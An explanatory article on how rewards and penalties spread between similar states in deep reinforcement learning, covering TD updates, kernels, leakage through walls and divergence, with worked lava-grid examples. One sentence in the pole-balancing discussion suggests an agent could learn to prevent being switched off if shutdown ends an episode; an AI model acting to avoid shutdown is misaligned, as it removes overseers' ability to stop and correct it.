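# How learned value and aversion spread between similar states in deep reinforcement learning

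## Value functions, penalties and function approximation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards and penalties instead of from examples of correct behaviour. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the quantities that determine the agent's choices. The network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update after one experience also changes its output for situations the agent has never met. The agent needs this spread to cope with new situations, but the spread also allows a penalty to affect behaviour far from where the agent received it.

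In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal brought +1 and stepping into the lava brought −1. An attempt ended when the agent reached either cell or after fifty steps. The researchers then switched learning off and placed the agents in unseen grids, where the lava could lie anywhere. An agent has never touched the lava in a new grid, but its network still assigns a value to every available move, including the move into the lava, because it produces an output for any image of the right size. Whether the move into the lava gets a low value depends on the network's starting weights and on how updates in the training grids changed them.

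### States, rewards and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the layout of the grid and the agent's position in it. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is the rule, which may involve chance, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. After each action, the environment supplies the next state and a reward, which is a single number. A penalty is a negative reward. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty cans. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

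The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead a reward or penalty matters. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so a penalty of −1 for entering a lava pool 15 steps away counts as −0.86 with γ = 0.99 and about −0.21 with γ = 0.9.

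The true value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The agent doesn't know this value in advance, so it learns an estimate. V(s) denotes the estimate for a state s, and Q(s,a) the estimate for taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. These estimates can differ greatly near a hazard. If the agent is in a cell with lava on its left and its policy is to walk away, V(s) can be high while Q(s, left) is near −1.

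### The temporal-difference update

One way to learn values is to wait until an episode (one complete attempt) is over, add up the rewards and move each estimate towards the total. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single step from s to s' with reward r, it computes the TD error

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

and changes V(s) by αδ, where α is a small step size. The first two terms form the target: the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Sutton and Barto compare this to a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes, spends 25 of them in a traffic jam and now expects to need another 25. A Monte Carlo learner would correct the original estimate only on arrival. A TD learner raises it towards 50 straight away, on the strength of another estimate. The name for learning from one's own estimates in this way is bootstrapping.

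Many agents in this field are based on Q-learning, a variant that applies the same idea to actions. Its target is r + γ max Q(s',a'), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

A terminal state ends the episode. No rewards follow it, so its value is zero by definition, and the target for the step that reaches it is just the last reward, r. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) includes this as a separate case in its algorithm. Suppose an agent's estimate for moving left is 0.4 and the move takes it into the lava, which ends the episode with a reward of −1. The target is −1, the TD error is −1.4, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.26. Further visits would move the estimate closer to −1.

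When an episode continues after a penalty, later rewards can offset it. The can-collecting robot receives −3 when it is rescued, but it then has a full battery and can collect more cans, so the target is −3 plus the discounted value of the fully charged state. If that state were worth 10 and γ were 0.9, the target would be +6, and the penalty would be hard to see in the learned value. When lava ends the episode, no later rewards offset the penalty. The target also doesn't include the agent's own estimate of future value, which makes it more reliable than the targets for ordinary steps.

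The end of an episode has a value of zero, which is good or bad only by comparison with what the agent would have received by continuing. Sutton and Barto describe a pole-balancing task that gives a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. Dropping the pole carries no penalty, but it cuts off all further reward, so the agent learns to prevent it. In a maze that gives −1 for every step before escape, the end of the episode is the best outcome because every further step adds another −1. The same comparison would apply to switching an agent off if the training setup treats shutdown as the end of an episode.

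### From tables to networks

The update rule doesn't specify how the agent stores its values. The simplest method is a table with one entry per state. A penalty then changes only the entry for the state in which it occurred, as Sutton and Barto stress. Three objects on different cells of a five-by-five grid can be arranged in 13,800 ways. An agent with a table would have to learn about the lava separately in each arrangement, and the entry for a new arrangement would still hold its starting value. In their work on video games, Mnih and colleagues called this approach "totally impractical" because it estimates the value of every situation separately, without generalization.

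Function approximation replaces the table with a formula whose parameters all states share. In the linear version a designer describes each state by a list of features x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on, and the value is their weighted sum:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

A TD update changes each weight by αδ times its feature, so a weight whose feature is zero in the current state does not change. Let x₁ be 1 when lava lies in a neighbouring cell and 0 otherwise. When the agent falls into lava, the update lowers w₁, which lowers the value of every state next to lava, in every grid, whether or not the agent has visited it. States where x₁ is 0 keep their value unless they share another active feature with the state the agent fell from.

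The designer therefore largely determines how far a penalty spreads. Sutton and Barto describe a scheme in which the features are overlapping circles laid over the state space. An update at one state affects every state that shares a circle with it, and the effect is stronger the more circles they share. Larger circles spread the effect further. In a cruder scheme, they divide 1,000 states into ten groups of 100 with one weight per group, so one update changes 100 values by the same amount. At the other extreme, a table has a separate feature for each state, so an update changes only that state's value.

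A linear value function cannot represent a feature as bad only in combination with another unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. In Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing example, fast rotation means an imminent fall when the pole leans far over, but it can mean that the pole is righting itself when it is nearly upright. With only separate features for angle and speed, a penalty for falling would lower the estimated value of fast rotation at every angle.

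A neural network can represent such combinations because it builds its own features from the raw input during training. Its update has the same form as the linear one, except that each weight changes in proportion to how strongly it influences the value of the current state. Most of those weights also contribute to the values of other states, so those values change too, by an amount that depends on what the states have in common inside the network. Sutton and Barto point out that there are usually far fewer weights than states, so making the estimate for one state more accurate makes the estimates for others less accurate. Because nobody chose the network's features, the weights that change most after a penalty for stepping into red lava might respond to red cells next to the agent, to red anywhere on the screen, or to some incidental detail of the layout. The designer therefore has to measure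 which states the penalty affects, whereas in a linear system this can be read off from the features.

### What deep Q-networks and actor-critic agents learn

Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, on seven Atari games. The network takes the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs an estimate Q(s,a) for each valid action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. It stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so one encounter with a hazard can contribute to many updates, long after it happened. During training, they also set every negative reward to −1 to keep the size of the updates comparable between games. An agent trained this way can distinguish a slight penalty from a severe one only by what follows it.

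Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs action probabilities, and each update makes an action more probable if a good return followed it and less probable if a bad one did. Such an agent need not estimate values. It learns to assign a low probability to moving into the lava, and this can also spread to new states, since the policy network also shares weights across states.

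Actor-critic agents combine a learned value function with a learned policy. The critic learns values, typically by TD updates, and the actor changes the policy in the direction those values indicate (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) classes these agents as a form of policy search in which a learned value guides the improvement. After training, the actor alone chooses actions, so even if the critic gives a very low value to a lava pool the agent never met in training, that value does not keep the agent out of it. A DQN, by contrast, chooses actions using its value outputs.

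### Aversion, behaviour and correctness

Aversion here means a low learned value attached to a state or feature, and the avoidance that follows from it. The term comes from the study of animal learning, which shares some of its mathematics with reinforcement learning. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of classical conditioning, is the TD update with γ set to zero. This shared formula is not evidence that an agent feels anything, and the account of how values spread does not depend on whether it does. A pure policy-gradient agent has no learned values, so only its avoidance can be observed.

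Saying that an aversion has "generalized" can mean that the value of a new state has fallen, that the agent acts differently there, or that it should act differently there. These claims are easy to confuse, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

A fall in value doesn't always change behaviour, because an agent that always takes the highest-valued action responds only to the order of the values. If two actions are valued at 0.5 and 0.3 and a penalty elsewhere lowers both by 0.4, the agent still chooses the first, although the state's value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. If they are valued at 0.31 and 0.30, a change of 0.02 in one of them can reverse the choice. For this reason, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) measures churn separately for values and policies. It defines churn as the change in a network's output for inputs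 that were not in the training batch. It also cites *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), which found that a single update in a typical value-based agent changes the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay memory. This shows how easily choices flip in states the agent has already visited, but it doesn't directly measure what happens on new levels.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term interference for the effect of an update at one state on the predicted values of others. They treat it as necessary for generalizing to new observations, since an agent whose updates never affected its predictions for unseen states could learn nothing about them. Interference is not sufficient, because it can also spread wrong values. An agent can show a lot of interference when it avoids harmless red tiles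 after falling into red lava, or when its value estimate for real lava has risen because the last few goals it reached looked similar. Checking whether an agent has generalized correctly therefore requires comparing its predictions with the environment, since measurements inside the network can't show this.

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which chance determined whether a network would avoid lava. They trained nine DQNs on the same task from different random starting weights and compared their estimates in one unseen grid, where moving left led into the lava. The average of the nine estimates favoured a safe move, but one of the networks, acting alone, would have moved left.

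## How one update changes the value of other states

Kenton's nine networks were trained on the same task, but their estimates for the lava in an unseen grid still differed. When a single small update is made at one state, the change in any other state's value can be predicted with a short calculation from the step size, the TD error and a measure of how much that state and the updated one have in common inside the network.

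### From weights to values

A network with weights w computes V(s). The gradient ∇V(s) is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which V(s) rises as that weight rises. The TD update moves every weight in proportion to its entry in the list:

w_new = w + αδ∇V(s)

Now take another state s', which played no part in the update. (In this section s' stands for any other state, whether or not it follows s.) Its value depends on the same weights. If the weights change only a little, V(s') changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times its effect on V(s'):

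V_new(s') − V(s') ≈ ∇V(s') · (w_new − w)

The dot is an inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. Substituting the first line into the second gives

V_new(s') − V(s') ≈ αδK(s,s'), where K(s,s') = ∇V(s) · ∇V(s')

K is the kernel. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives this result for Q-learning, where the kernel compares state-action pairs. A penalty for moving left in one state can therefore change the value of moving right in another. The approximation omits terms that grow with the square of the weight change.

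The kernel of a state with itself is the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative, so a small enough update doesn't push the trained state's value away from its target. The kernel between two different states, s and s', can have either sign. If it is positive, a penalty at s also lowers the value of s'. If it is zero, the value of s' stays the same, and if it is negative, the value of s' rises. When values are stored in a table, the kernel between any two different states is zero.

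Agents usually train on batches, so the change at s' is usually the average of these terms over the batch. Tang and Berseth apply the formula to states outside the batch and derive a similar one for the policy network, in which the inner product of two policy gradients determines how an update in one state changes the action in another. The actor in an actor-critic agent therefore has its own kernel, and avoidance can spread in the actor differently from how low value spreads in the critic.

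In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) distinguish the kernel K(s,s') from its effect on the agent's errors, which depends on the product δ(s)δ(s')K(s,s'), where δ is the TD error. When the kernel is positive, a small update at s reduces the error at s' if the two TD errors have the same sign and increases it if they have opposite signs.

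### Lava, an acid pool and a red door

In a linear value function, the gradient is the feature vector, so the kernel is the dot product of the two states' feature vectors. When features are either 0 or 1, this is the number of active features the states share. Achiam and colleagues show that the formula is exact for linear value functions and that the kernel stays the same throughout training.

Suppose a designer describes states by three features: red, liquid edge and doorway. Lava is (1,1,0), an acid pool the agent has never encountered is (0,1,0), and a harmless red door is (1,0,1). All weights start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −1.

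The first time the agent falls into lava, the TD error is −1. Lava's kernel with itself is 2, so its value changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The pool shares only the liquid edge with lava, and the door shares only the colour, so each has a kernel of 1 with lava and its value falls by 0.1. The weights for red and liquid edge are now −0.1 each, and the doorway weight is still 0.

The second fall has a smaller effect because the error is now −0.8. Each update removes a fifth of the remaining error, so lava's value approaches −1 as the red and liquid-edge weights approach −0.5 each. The estimates for the pool and the door both approach −0.5 as well. This spread makes the pool's estimate more accurate if its true value is −1, but it makes the door's estimate less accurate because the door's true value is 0.

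The kernel contains no information about danger, which enters the calculation only through the target in the state where the agent received the penalty. A harmless puddle with a liquid edge would have the same features as the acid pool and therefore the same value of −0.5. A deadly electric fence with none of the three features would stay at 0.

Suppose the agent also walks through the red door, which has a target of 0. The door's value is −0.5, so its error is +0.5, and one update raises the red and doorway weights by 0.05 each. Lava is also red, so its value rises to −0.95. The next lava update lowers the red and liquid-edge weights by 0.005 each. As training alternates between the two states, lava updates lower the red weight and door updates raise it again. Only lava updates change the liquid-edge weight, so it keeps falling, and only door updates change the doorway weight, so it keeps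 rising. The weights eventually settle at −1/3 for red, −2/3 for liquid-edge and 1/3 for doorway.

| State | Features | After one lava update | Trained on lava alone | Trained on lava and red door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | (1,1,0) | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Acid pool | (0,1,0) | −0.1 | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Red door | (1,0,1) | −0.1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Plain doorway | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |

Training on the harmless door has moved part of the penalty from redness to the liquid edge, so the pool's value is now lower. It has also given plain doorways a positive value, although the agent has never received a reward in one, because the doorway weight rose to offset the penalty for the door's redness.

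A safe example can also remove a useful aversion. Suppose the agent trains on lava and on a harmless puddle with features (0,1,0), but not on the red door. The weights become (−1, 0, 0). The red door now has a value of −1, and the acid pool has a value of 0 because its features are identical to the puddle's. Further training on these features cannot give the acid pool and the puddle different values.

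The result also depends on the starting weights. Raising the red weight by some amount and lowering the other two by the same amount leaves the values of lava and the red door unchanged, so training on those two states never corrects a difference of this kind. From other starting weights, the agent could end at (0, −1, 0), where the pool is worth −1, or at (−1, 0, 1), where the pool is worth 0. Both fit lava and the door perfectly. This is one way networks with the same training can assign different values to states in a new grid. Also training on a plain doorway with a target of 0 would remove the ambiguity here, because only (0, −1, 0) fits all three states.

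### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

In a neural network, the kernel also depends on the units between input and output. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit j multiplies the inputs x by its incoming weights, adds them up and outputs the result h_j, or 0 if the result is negative. The network's value is the sum of these outputs, each times an outgoing weight v_j. Working out the gradients gives

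K(s,s') = Σ h_j(s)h_j(s') + (x · x') Σ v_j²

where the second sum includes only units that are active in both states. The first part measures how far the two states activate the same hidden units. The second measures the overlap of the inputs themselves, as passed on by the units the states share.

A network with a single hidden unit shows how much this can alter the spread. Suppose the unit has incoming weights (1, 1, −2) and an outgoing weight of 1. Its total input is 2 for lava, 1 for the pool and −1 for the red door, so it is inactive for the door. Lava's kernel is 6 with itself, 3 with the pool and 0 with the door. A lava penalty therefore lowers the pool's value by half as much as lava's and doesn't affect the door's, even though the door and lava are the same colour. If the incoming weights are (2, −1, 0) instead, the door's value falls as much as lava's and the pool's doesn't change.

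A network's weights usually start at random, so chance decides which of these patterns a small network begins with. In a wide network, the differences between thousands of units tend to average out. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that with a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel approaches a fixed function of the two inputs as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays constant during training. This function depends only on the network's depth, the type of unit and the variance of the starting weights. Each hidden unit changes very little, but together these small changes alter the output substantially. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes the main principle as approximating the network by a linear function around its starting weights. An infinitely wide network therefore learns like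 a linear value function with a very large, fixed set of features.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, give an explicit formula for this limit for units of the kind described above, with all inputs scaled to length 1. For one hidden layer it simplifies to

K = c/2 + c·arcsin(c)/π + √(1 − c²)/(2π)

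where c is the inner product of the two scaled inputs. Lava's kernel is 1 with itself, 0.64 with the acid pool, 0.47 with the red door and 0.16 with a plain doorway. If all values start at 0 and the agent trains on lava alone until it reaches −1, the other three fall to −0.64, −0.47 and −0.16. The plain doorway loses value without sharing a single input feature with lava, because some hidden units respond to both.

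Training on the red door as well, with a target of 0, lowers the pool's value further, to −0.73, and raises the plain doorway's value to +0.18. The safe example therefore shifts the penalty in the same direction as in the linear case.

In the infinite-width limit, rewards do not affect the kernel. If an agent fell into a hundred kinds of dangerous liquid and walked through a hundred harmless red doors, its learned values would reflect these experiences, but its kernel would still give colour and liquid edges the same relative weight as at the start. The network could not develop new features that made later penalties spread more selectively.

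### States the agent never updates

Lyle and colleagues use the kernel to describe how values change in states that the agent never updates. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes a finite set of states, a fixed policy and a fixed kernel. The agent makes TD updates only on a training subset. In the limit of very small steps, the value of any state s', trained or untrained, changes at the rate

dV(s')/dt = Σ K(s',s)δ(s)

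where the sum runs over the training states. This is the one-step formula applied continuously. An untrained state has no TD error of its own in the sum, so only errors elsewhere can move its value. If its kernel with every training state is zero, it keeps its starting value forever.

They also derive the value that an untrained state has reached at any point in training:

V(s') = V₀(s') + k(s')K_train⁻¹(V_train − V₀,train)

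Here V₀ gives the starting values, k(s') lists the kernels between s' and the training states, and K_train is the matrix of kernels among the training states. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix corrects for overlap between the training states, so that their shared features aren't counted twice.

In the linear example with lava and the red door, K_train has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and the values of the two states have changed by −1 and 0. Multiplying these changes by the inverse of K_train gives coefficients of −2/3 for lava and +1/3 for the door. The pool has a kernel of 1 with lava and 0 with the door, so its value is −2/3. A plain doorway has a kernel of 0 with lava and 1 with the door, so its value is +1/3. The door has a nonzero coefficient even though its value is back at 0, because training had to cancel the penalty that spread to it from lava.

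The theorem differs from ordinary regression in that the target for a training state can include the estimate for an untrained next state, so an error that has spread to the untrained state can return to the training states through bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues illustrate this with a circle of 50 states, in which the policy always moves to the next state and the only reward is at state 25. The agent updates only the first 40 states. State 40 leads to state 41, so its target depends on a value that the agent never trains directly.

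They compared kernels of different widths on this circle. With a narrow kernel, the agent fitted the training states well but predicted zero for all the others. With a wide kernel and Monte Carlo targets, it made smaller errors on the untrained states but could not reproduce the sharp jump in value at the reward. With the same kernel and TD targets, the predictions diverged at a discount factor of 0.99. A kernel wide enough to carry useful information to new states can also make learning unstable.

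### Changing batches and frozen targets

Theorem 4.2 describes an agent that trains on the whole training set at once, with targets that change continuously with its estimates. A typical DQN trains on one small batch at a time, and many versions compute their targets from a frozen copy of the network that they update periodically.

St-Arnaud and colleagues extend the theory to this kind of training. They divide training into intervals, each with its own batch and with targets from a frozen copy of the network. They prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays the same when the batch changes, and they give an exact solution for the values within each interval. The value of an unseen state and action is its starting value plus one correction for every batch so far. Each correction depends on the kernel between the unseen pair and the batch, the errors on the batch at the start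 of its interval, and how long the agent trained on it.

They point out that the order and selection of batches affect the result even though the kernel is constant. In the linear example, if the agent trains on lava until its value is −1 and then trains only on the red door until the door's value returns to 0, lava's value rises to −0.75. In the reverse order, lava ends at −1 and the door at −0.5. In both cases, the agent ends with the correct value only for the state it trained on last.

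They tested the method in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. They used the exact solution instead of a neural network. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. To keep training stable, they held the stored data fixed for several batches at a time and gradually reduced the step size, restarting this schedule each time they collected new data.

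Because they had a formula for every value, they could also search the whole grid for states and actions with extreme predicted values, which they used to find new experiences worth trying. After 1,000 learning steps on an eight-by-eight grid, this search raised a DQN's average score from 0.0 to 0.10 and raised the score of a variant with softer action choices from 0.74 to 1.02. The same kind of search could in principle find harmless states to which an aversion has spread.

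The theory behind these results assumes an infinitely wide network, deterministic transitions and a finite set of states and actions. The task contained no hazards, and its only negative rewards were penalties of 0.01 for moving away from the next subgoal. The experiment shows that the model can keep up with changing data, but it doesn't test whether the model predicts how a finite network spreads a penalty.

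### Where the approximation fails

The one-step formula assumes that the gradients barely change during the update. The earlier network with one hidden unit, incoming weights of (1, 1, −2) and an outgoing weight of 1 starts with a value of 2 for lava and 1 for the pool. If the lava target is −1, the error is −3. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the pool's value falls by 0.9, but it actually falls by 0.72 because the incoming and outgoing weights change together. With a step size of 0.01, the predicted fall is 0.09 and the actual fall is 0.0882. Making the step ten times smaller makes the gap between the predicted and actual falls a hundred times smaller. Achiam and colleagues list overly large steps as a separate cause of failure in deep Q-learning, because the values then no longer move in any meaningful relation to their targets.

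The formula also fails when the optimizer uses momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so an earlier penalty continues to have an effect. Suppose 90% of each step in the linear example comes from this average and 10% from the current state. The first lava update then lowers the pool's value by only 0.01. If the next update is for a plain doorway whose error is zero, the formula predicts no change anywhere, but momentum lowers the pool's value by another 0.009. Bengio and colleagues add a term for the running average to account for this.

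Many optimizers also give each weight its own step size, so a feature with a small gradient can still change a lot. Lyle and colleagues found that the changes these optimizers produce can differ greatly from the gradient products, so they made an update for one state and measured how the outputs for the other states changed.

Changing features cause a longer-lasting problem. In the one-unit network, the single update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the kernel between lava and the pool from 3 to 1.14. The next lava penalty will therefore spread by a different amount, and predicting that amount requires the new gradients. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes how gradient descent adapts the kernel to the current task, and it equates this process with feature learning, which the infinite-width theory leaves out.

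Reinforcement learning also departs from the conditions behind the theory's guarantees. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) names two of them: a kernel that is well-behaved at the start, which random weights make very likely, and one that remains stable during training. It argues that reinforcement learning violates the assumption of random starting weights. As the agent's policy and targets change, the network has to fit new data with weights already shaped by earlier data. The kernel of a new network may therefore be a poor guide to where a penalty will spread once the agent has trained for a while.

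## How bootstrapping carries a penalty further

The kernel describes the change that a single update makes. In TD learning, bootstrapping then carries that change back to states that lead to the affected states. Whether this helps the agent depends on whether the first state's low value was accurate.

### Correct and spurious spread

Suppose a corridor ends in lava and the agent's policy is to walk straight down it. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of −1 for entering the lava, the values of the last three cells before it settle at −0.81, −0.9 and −1. These values are correct because they equal the discounted returns the agent would receive from those cells. This backward spread lets an agent learn about hazards whose harm comes several steps after the mistake.

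A second corridor, with no lava in it, might run alongside the first with a solid wall between them. If the network receives only coordinates as input, cells on opposite sides of the wall have almost identical inputs and therefore a large positive kernel. The safe cells along the wall lose value, although no path leads from them to the lava. Bootstrapping then spreads this error to other cells in the safe corridor, including cells too far from the lava for the original update to have affected them much.

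Even when value spreads correctly between states, it is correct only for a particular policy. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that can reach a piece of cheese (+1) only through a narrow corridor with lava (−1) on both sides. The paper's method computes the values of a policy that moves at random, and the agent then picks the action with the highest value. A random walker in the corridor will probably step into lava before it reaches the other end, so the values are negative in the corridor and in the mouse's room, and they decrease as the mouse approaches the corridor. The mouse therefore stays away and never gets the cheese, although it could safely walk straight through. This excessive aversion involves no approximation error, because every value is accurate for the random walker.

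### Value that leaks through walls

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, made the first detailed study of the spurious kind, which they named leakage propagation. Their agent moves in random directions, in steps of 20 units, across a 400-by-300-unit map with walls and small circular zones that give a reward of +30. The task is only to estimate the values of this random policy, with γ = 0.99, from 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps each.

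They trained one network by TD and another by Monte Carlo regression. For comparison, they estimated the true values by simulating 1,000 trajectories from each point on a grid.

One map has two rooms with no connection between them and a reward zone only in the lower room, so the true value is zero throughout the upper room. The Monte Carlo network overestimated the value in a narrow strip just above the wall, while the TD network overestimated it in a large part of the upper room. In an S-shaped map, value leaked into the middle corridor from both sides.

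The same group explains the difference with three states in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019). The first state is on the rewarding side of the wall, the second is just across the wall in the empty room, and the third is deep in the empty room, on a path that leads to the second. The network overestimates the second state because it resembles the first. A Monte Carlo target for the third state contains only the rewards that followed it, which are all zero. A TD target for the third state contains the second state's estimate, so the error spreads to the third state.

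None of these maps contains a penalty, and the clearest leaks raise the estimated value of places that are worth nothing. The closest result to a spreading aversion in these experiments comes from the two-room map, where TD also underestimated the value of the room with the reward. The researchers interpret this as possible negative leakage from the empty room.

Sharp boundaries also occur without walls. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) computed action values for 10,000 pole angles in a simple pole-balancing task, with the other variables at zero, and found jumps between neighbouring angles. Adding random actions made the jumps smaller but didn't remove them.

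### How far the error travels

Penedones and colleagues also work out the spread exactly in a simple Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state s above 0, the agent moves to s + 1 with probability p or to s − 1 with probability q = 1 − p, where p is below 0.5. From state 0 it always moves to state 1. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero.

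State 0 stands for the strip beside a wall. Suppose the approximation holds its value at b, whatever the agent experiences, while all other values are free to change. The average TD update then leaves V(s) unchanged when

V(s) = γpV(s+1) + γqV(s−1)

Substituting V(s) = b·rˢ and dividing by b·rˢ⁻¹ gives

pγr² − r + qγ = 0

This equation has two solutions. The larger is above 1, so values would grow without limit away from the boundary, which TD cannot produce from bounded starting values. The smaller solution remains:

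r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

TD therefore settles at b·rˢ, an error that shrinks by the same factor with every step. In the paper b is positive, so the error is an overestimate. The equation is linear, so a negative b gives the same curve below zero. The table shows the values for p = 0.4 and b = −1.

| Discount factor | 1 step away | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.73 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.002 |
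| 0.99 | −0.96 | −0.80 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| 0.999 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.91 |

Monte Carlo regression would give zero everywhere except at state 0, because every return in the chain is zero.

The values in the table would be exactly right if state 0 were a real hazard that ended the episode with a penalty of −1 on entry. In that case, rˢ would be the average discount on the penalty, which arrives when the walker first reaches state 0. TD uses its current estimates as targets whether or not they are correct, so a spurious penalty spreads as far as a real one.

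Far-sighted agents leak more because their own estimates make up more of each target. Penedones and colleagues add a second explanation, based on a result by Yann Ollivier. For random walks like these, in which each move is as frequent as its reverse, TD performs gradient descent on

γ × (differences in error between successive states) + (1 − γ) × (mean squared error)

The first term is zero if all states have the same error, however large. At γ = 0.99, it has 99 times the weight of the second. In the chain, the first term pulls every state's value toward b, the second pulls every value except state 0's toward zero, and the curve b·rˢ balances the two.

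An older theorem limits the error of the TD solution to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the approximation allows, or about 7.1 times at γ = 0.99. In the chain with p = 0.4, the actual ratio is about 2.2. Penedones and colleagues point out that the theorem does not predict leakage, since an error confined to state 0 would also satisfy the bound.

### When the agent chooses its own moves

The chain describes an agent that evaluates a fixed, random policy. The sign of the error matters much more in Q-learning, where the target uses the best available action. Suppose the agent can choose whether to step away or back. The condition for a settled value becomes

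V(s) = γ max(V(s−1), V(s+1))

With b = −1, the value of every state beyond state 0 stays at zero, because each has a better neighbour than state 0. Only the action that moves from state 1 to state 0 gets a low value. With b = +1, the value of state s settles at γˢ, which is still 0.90 ten steps away when γ = 0.99. Taking the maximum therefore stops the false penalty after one step, but spreads the false reward further than the random walk did.

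Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related loop in deep Q-networks in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. A reward for an action raises the estimate for the same action in the next state, because the two states look alike. The maximum then tends to select that action, which raises the target again. Replaying a single transition with reward r can raise its value to r/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99. They argue that the loop occurs only with positive rewards. In recordings from the Atari game *Alien*, they found that the maximum selected the same action again unusually often.

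A false penalty can still spread in Q-learning if it lowers the values of all actions in a state, since the maximum then falls too. It can also spread in the critic of an actor-critic agent, because the critic usually evaluates the agent's own policy, including any moves towards the misjudged states.

### When learning does not settle at all

Leakage leaves the agent with stable but wrong values. Boyan and Moore (1994), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, earlier showed that combining bootstrapping with generalization can keep the values from settling. They studied value iteration, which uses a known model of the environment to repeatedly recompute each state's value from those of its neighbours. After each round, they fitted a smooth function to the values of 256 sample states.

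In their simplest task, the agent crosses a square to a goal in one corner, and each short step costs 0.5. The true cost of reaching the goal is a linear function of position, which a quadratic function can represent exactly. But a quadratic cannot represent the intermediate estimates during learning, which are flat across most of the square and drop near the goal. The fitted function underestimated the cost in the corner opposite the goal. The next round of updates used that underestimate to calculate the cost of moving away from the goal, so that cost also came out too low. The underestimate grew with every round, and the resulting policy led away from the goal.

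They then added two puddles that carried a high penalty for stepping through them. They used locally weighted regression, which fits each point mainly from nearby samples and could reproduce the true values almost perfectly. Value iteration still diverged, as it did with a neural network. An agent may therefore fail to learn the correct values even when it can represent them.

Boyan and Moore proposed replacing the bootstrapped estimates with the total penalties along complete simulated paths. In a reply with the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1995) disputed the need for this. He solved all their control tasks by using features that each covered a small region and learning from the agent's ongoing experience. Performance was always substantially worse when he used actual outcomes instead of bootstrapping.

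Modern agents often take their targets from a frozen copy of the network, called a target network. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, show that this can counteract badly conditioned updates, which change some combinations of weights far more than others. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves that under certain conditions on the features and step size, linear Q-learning with a target network converges to an exact solution of the usual Q-learning equation for those features. Target networks therefore help learning converge, but they don't correct the solution it reaches. In the chain, an agent that starts at zero and fully fits each frozen target would extend the error by one state each time the copy is refreshed, and would still end at b·rˢ.

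### Keeping separate places apart

If leakage starts because two states look alike, a better description of the states should reduce it. Penedones and colleagues tested this by splitting the network in two. The first part converted the coordinates into a new two-dimensional description. They then froze this description, and the second part learned values from it.

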